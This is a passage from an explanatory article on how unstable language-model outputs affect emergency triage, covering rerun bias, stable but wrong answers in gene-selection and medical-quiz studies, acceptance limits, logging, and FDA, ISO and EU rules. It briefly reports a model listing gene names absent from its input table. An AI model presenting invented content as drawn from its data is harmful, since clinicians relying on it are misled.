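The FDA warns in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that acceptable results in some groups of patients can mask worse results in others. Suppose the action changes between runs for 1% of the 270 patients who speak the staff's language and for 10% of the 30 who need an interpreter. The overall rate is 1.9%, which may look acceptable, but the patients who need an interpreter account for more than half of the changes while making up only a tenth of all patients.

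The FDA recommends separate results by factors including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease and clinical site. It asks for enough patients in each group to make the results meaningful, but for full statistical power only where the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group. Thirty patients in a group are too few to show that the output is stable, because even if it changed for none of them, the true rate of change could be nearly 10%.

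### Asking again until the answer fits

The figure of 1.2 delays a day assumes one run per patient. In a crowded department, staff might rerun the model whenever it recommends immediate treatment, and stop at the first "wait". With up to three runs, each of the 12 urgent patients has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one "wait". The model would then delay about 3.3 urgent patients a day, more than the fixed rule does.

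A nurse who reruns the model only when its answer surprises her is favoring answers that fit what she already believed, even if she doesn't intend to. Five runs of one of Suzuki's prompts returned all three labels, so a manufacturer who wanted "Satisfied" on its paperwork could have rerun the prompt until that label came up.

People using a chatbot at home can do this too, and no one else will see the answers they ignore. According to Mondaq's summary, the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

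To stop users from rerunning a model until it gives the answer they want, a hospital can let the first result stand unless a clinician overrides it and records a reason. It can also use a majority vote, with the number of runs and the voting rule fixed in advance. Deterministic serving prevents the problem only while the input stays the same. A user can still reword the notes, and rewording alone changed Claude Opus 4.6's advice for the asthma patient in all five runs.

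### Stable answers that are wrong

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested stability and correctness separately on a task with a known answer. The statistics program DESeq2 produced a table showing how strongly each gene's activity differed between two conditions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 then selected genes from this table, ten times per prompt. Riasat compared their lists with DESeq2's using the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

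In one task, each model chose the top 20 genes from a borderline group and returned the same genes in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly (1.00), GPT-5.2's scored 0.14, and Claude's scored 0.00. If both lists had 20 genes, a score of 0.14 means GPT-5.2 got five right.

Claude also scored zero when it only had to list the genes below a significance cut-off, and in another task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Riasat interprets these names as hallucinations. I suspect the model didn't receive the table properly, because it failed completely at simple filtering. In either case, repeating the runs didn't reveal the fault, but checking the names against the table did. A hospital could similarly check that every vital sign in an explanation appears in the patient's notes.

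The study used a single dataset, and ordinary software can do this kind of filtering exactly. Medical questions are closer to triage. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested small medical models on 91 questions about children's hormone disorders, each with five options. The researchers ran the four best models ten times per question at several temperatures. They also ran each model at temperature 0 on two machines with different builds of CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its GPUs.

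| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0 | Same right answer in ten runs | Same wrong answer in ten runs | Same answer on both machines | Difference in accuracy between machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 35% | 14 | 11 | 60% | 4.4 points |
| Diabetica-o1 | 33% | 5 | 4 | 63% | 2.2 points |
| Diabetica-7B | 30% | 13 | 16 | 75% | 1.1 points |
| Meditron3-8B | 33% | 2 | 0 | 45% | 1.1 points |

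The third and fourth columns count questions at a temperature of 0.3. Across the four models, all ten runs agreed in 65 cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 31 of them.

In the study by D'Amario and colleagues, 52% of the unanimous answers were right, compared with about a third of all answers. Their conclusion that high consistency doesn't indicate correctness is therefore slightly too strong. How well agreement predicts correctness depends on the model. At a temperature of 1.0, HuatuoGPT was right on 10 of its 14 unanimous answers, but Diabetica-7B was right on only 3 of 10, no better than its usual accuracy.

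Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 also exposed some of HuatuoGPT's errors. Its unanimous wrong answers fell from 11 to 4, while its unanimous right answers fell only from 14 to 10. To look for such errors, a hospital could therefore test at a higher temperature than it plans to use, as long as it reports those results separately.

In the comparison between machines, accuracy moved by at most 4.4 percentage points, yet 25 to 55% of the answers changed, so a hospital can't rely on accuracy to show whether an upgrade has changed a model's answers. D'Amario and colleagues attribute the changes to the CUDA builds, but the machines also had different GPUs, which may have caused some or all of them. Reviewers had to interpret many rambling answers by hand, which may have added some apparent changes. These models were right only about a third of the time, so a better model would probably change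 fewer answers.

### An acceptance rule

The hospital should set its limits before the test, as the FDA also recommends in its draft guidance. A workable rule has four parts:

1. Two runs may lead to different actions for no more than a set share of typical arrivals. Borderline patients get their own limit.
2. Urgent patients whom the system sends to wait may make up no more than a set share of arrivals. This count includes patients whom it delays in every run.
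3. A nurse decides whenever the model is close to a tie, its output is unreadable, or the patient belongs to a group that the test didn't cover.
4. The hospital repeats the test after any change of model, route, prompt or hardware.

The table applies limits of 1% for changed actions and 0.5% for under-triage to three systems with 300 arrivals a day. The figures are expected values for typical arrivals.

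| System | Two runs lead to different actions | Urgent patients delayed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that sends 12 urgent patients to wait in 10% of runs | 0.72% | 0.4% | Within both limits |
| The fixed rule | 0% | 1% | Too much under-triage |
| A model that treats 12 non-urgent patients at once in half of runs | 2% | 0% | Too many changes |

The last system does not directly delay any urgent patients, but each day it gives about six people an immediate bed essentially at random, while others with the same condition wait.

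These limits are only illustrations. A hospital could set its own by having its nurses triage the same cases and requiring the system to under-triage no more often than they do. If a nurse will see the model's output before deciding, the hospital should also test the nurse and model together, since the nurse may catch some errors and accept others.

In a real test, the upper confidence limit, not just the estimate, has to be below the allowed rate. Confirming an under-triage rate below 0.5% takes about 600 arrivals with known correct levels, even if the system under-triages none of them. Most arrivals in a random sample aren't urgent, so the hospital should add urgent cases from its records and weight the results accordingly.

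A system that fails the test could still summarize the notes for a nurse who assigns the level herself, or act alone only on a group of patients for whom it passed a separate test.

### What to log

Without a record of each decision, a hospital can't tell whether a delayed patient was unlucky in one run or would have been delayed in all of them. For every patient, the software should save:

- the exact input to the model, including any old records that the system retrieved;
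- the full output, the category, its probability if available, and the action that followed;
- the model identifier, route, prompt version and settings;
- on the hospital's own server, the versions of the inference engine, GPU driver and CUDA, the GPU model, and the settings that control batching;
- the time of every run, including runs whose result nobody used;
- the nurse's level, whether she chose it before seeing the model's, and the reason for any override;
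- the final diagnosis and how long the patient waited, once these are known.

If a system has several steps, saving a hash of each step's output helps show where a change began. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the data changes. When Suzuki switched to another GPU model, 34 labels changed, and 30 of those changes could be traced to the final model step using the hashes. For the other four, the retrieved passages were also different, so retrieval may have been responsible.

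The hospital should keep the outputs as well as the means to regenerate them. Suzuki points out that EU law requires manufacturers to keep a device's technical documentation for at least ten years, while vendors retire hosted models on a few months' notice.

### Retesting after a change

After a planned change, the hospital should run the same cases again and compare the actions patient by patient. It should apply both limits to the new results, because a change that makes the decisions steadier can also make more of them wrong.

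The hospital also needs a routine check because the model can be updated without notice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal to repeat a performance test every night for this reason. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get medical devices cleared, and it wants the FDA to accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterward. The nightly test is a sensible precaution whether or not the FDA agrees.

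Suppose a hospital reruns 100 fixed cases each night, and normally about one action differs from a stored reference. If the differences are independent, five or more would occur by chance only about once in 290 nights, so five would be a reasonable trigger for a full retest. On a deterministic server, even one difference shows that something has changed.

### Binding duties

None of the rules described here sets a maximum flip rate or requires identical outputs. In the United States, a manufacturer's duties depend first on whether its software is a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find this hard to determine. Decision-support software is excluded from that category only if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that puts patients in a queue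 without such a review would probably not qualify for the exclusion.

Device manufacturers must follow the FDA's quality regulation, 21 CFR Part 820. Since February 2026, it has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage quality. The standard is otherwise voluntary, but incorporation makes it binding on these manufacturers.

Subclause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 requires a company to validate the software it uses in its quality system for the intended use, and to revalidate it when the software changes. That would cover a tool like Suzuki's, which checks a manufacturer's documents, but not the triage product the manufacturer sells, which has to meet the regulation's separate requirements for validating a design and controlling changes to it. Manufacturers must also manage risks and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA.

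The US rules have a gap for silent updates. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a design change triggers new verification after release, but that a generative system's performance can drift without a design change.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", but it gives no number for consistency. An amending regulation, 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026. According to Suzuki, the high-risk requirements, which also include logging events, now apply from 2028 to medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, an organization that checks products before sale. The Act lists emergency patient triage separately as a high-risk use, which may have a different start date, so a hospital or vendor should check which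 date applies to its system.

### Advice and proposals

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance isn't binding, and "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended, not required. The agency recommends repeatability and reproducibility studies "when feasible, and appropriate". It adds that such studies can help it judge how uncertain a device's outputs are, even where no rule for that type of device mentions them.

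The guidance still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the head of the agency's device center still planned to issue it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

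The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI has even less force. The FDA, which took comments on it until October 19, states that it doesn't set out the agency's expectations. It is still a useful source of tests. According to Innolitics, the proposed tests include repeated runs, paraphrased inputs and reordered information, and they check for both kinds of escalation error. The FDA would apply them to the finished device as people will use it, not to the underlying model alone. A September 2026 draft from Japan's device regulator also lists reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate, according to Suzuki.

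Proposed rules for drug manufacturing come closest to requiring identical outputs. Suzuki describes a draft annex to the EU's manufacturing rules that would allow only models with deterministic output and exclude language models from critical uses. The annex's drafters have since discussed allowing generative models depending on the risk.

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025 with a narrow language-model function under clinicians' supervision. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation and a deterministic protocol makes the decisions.
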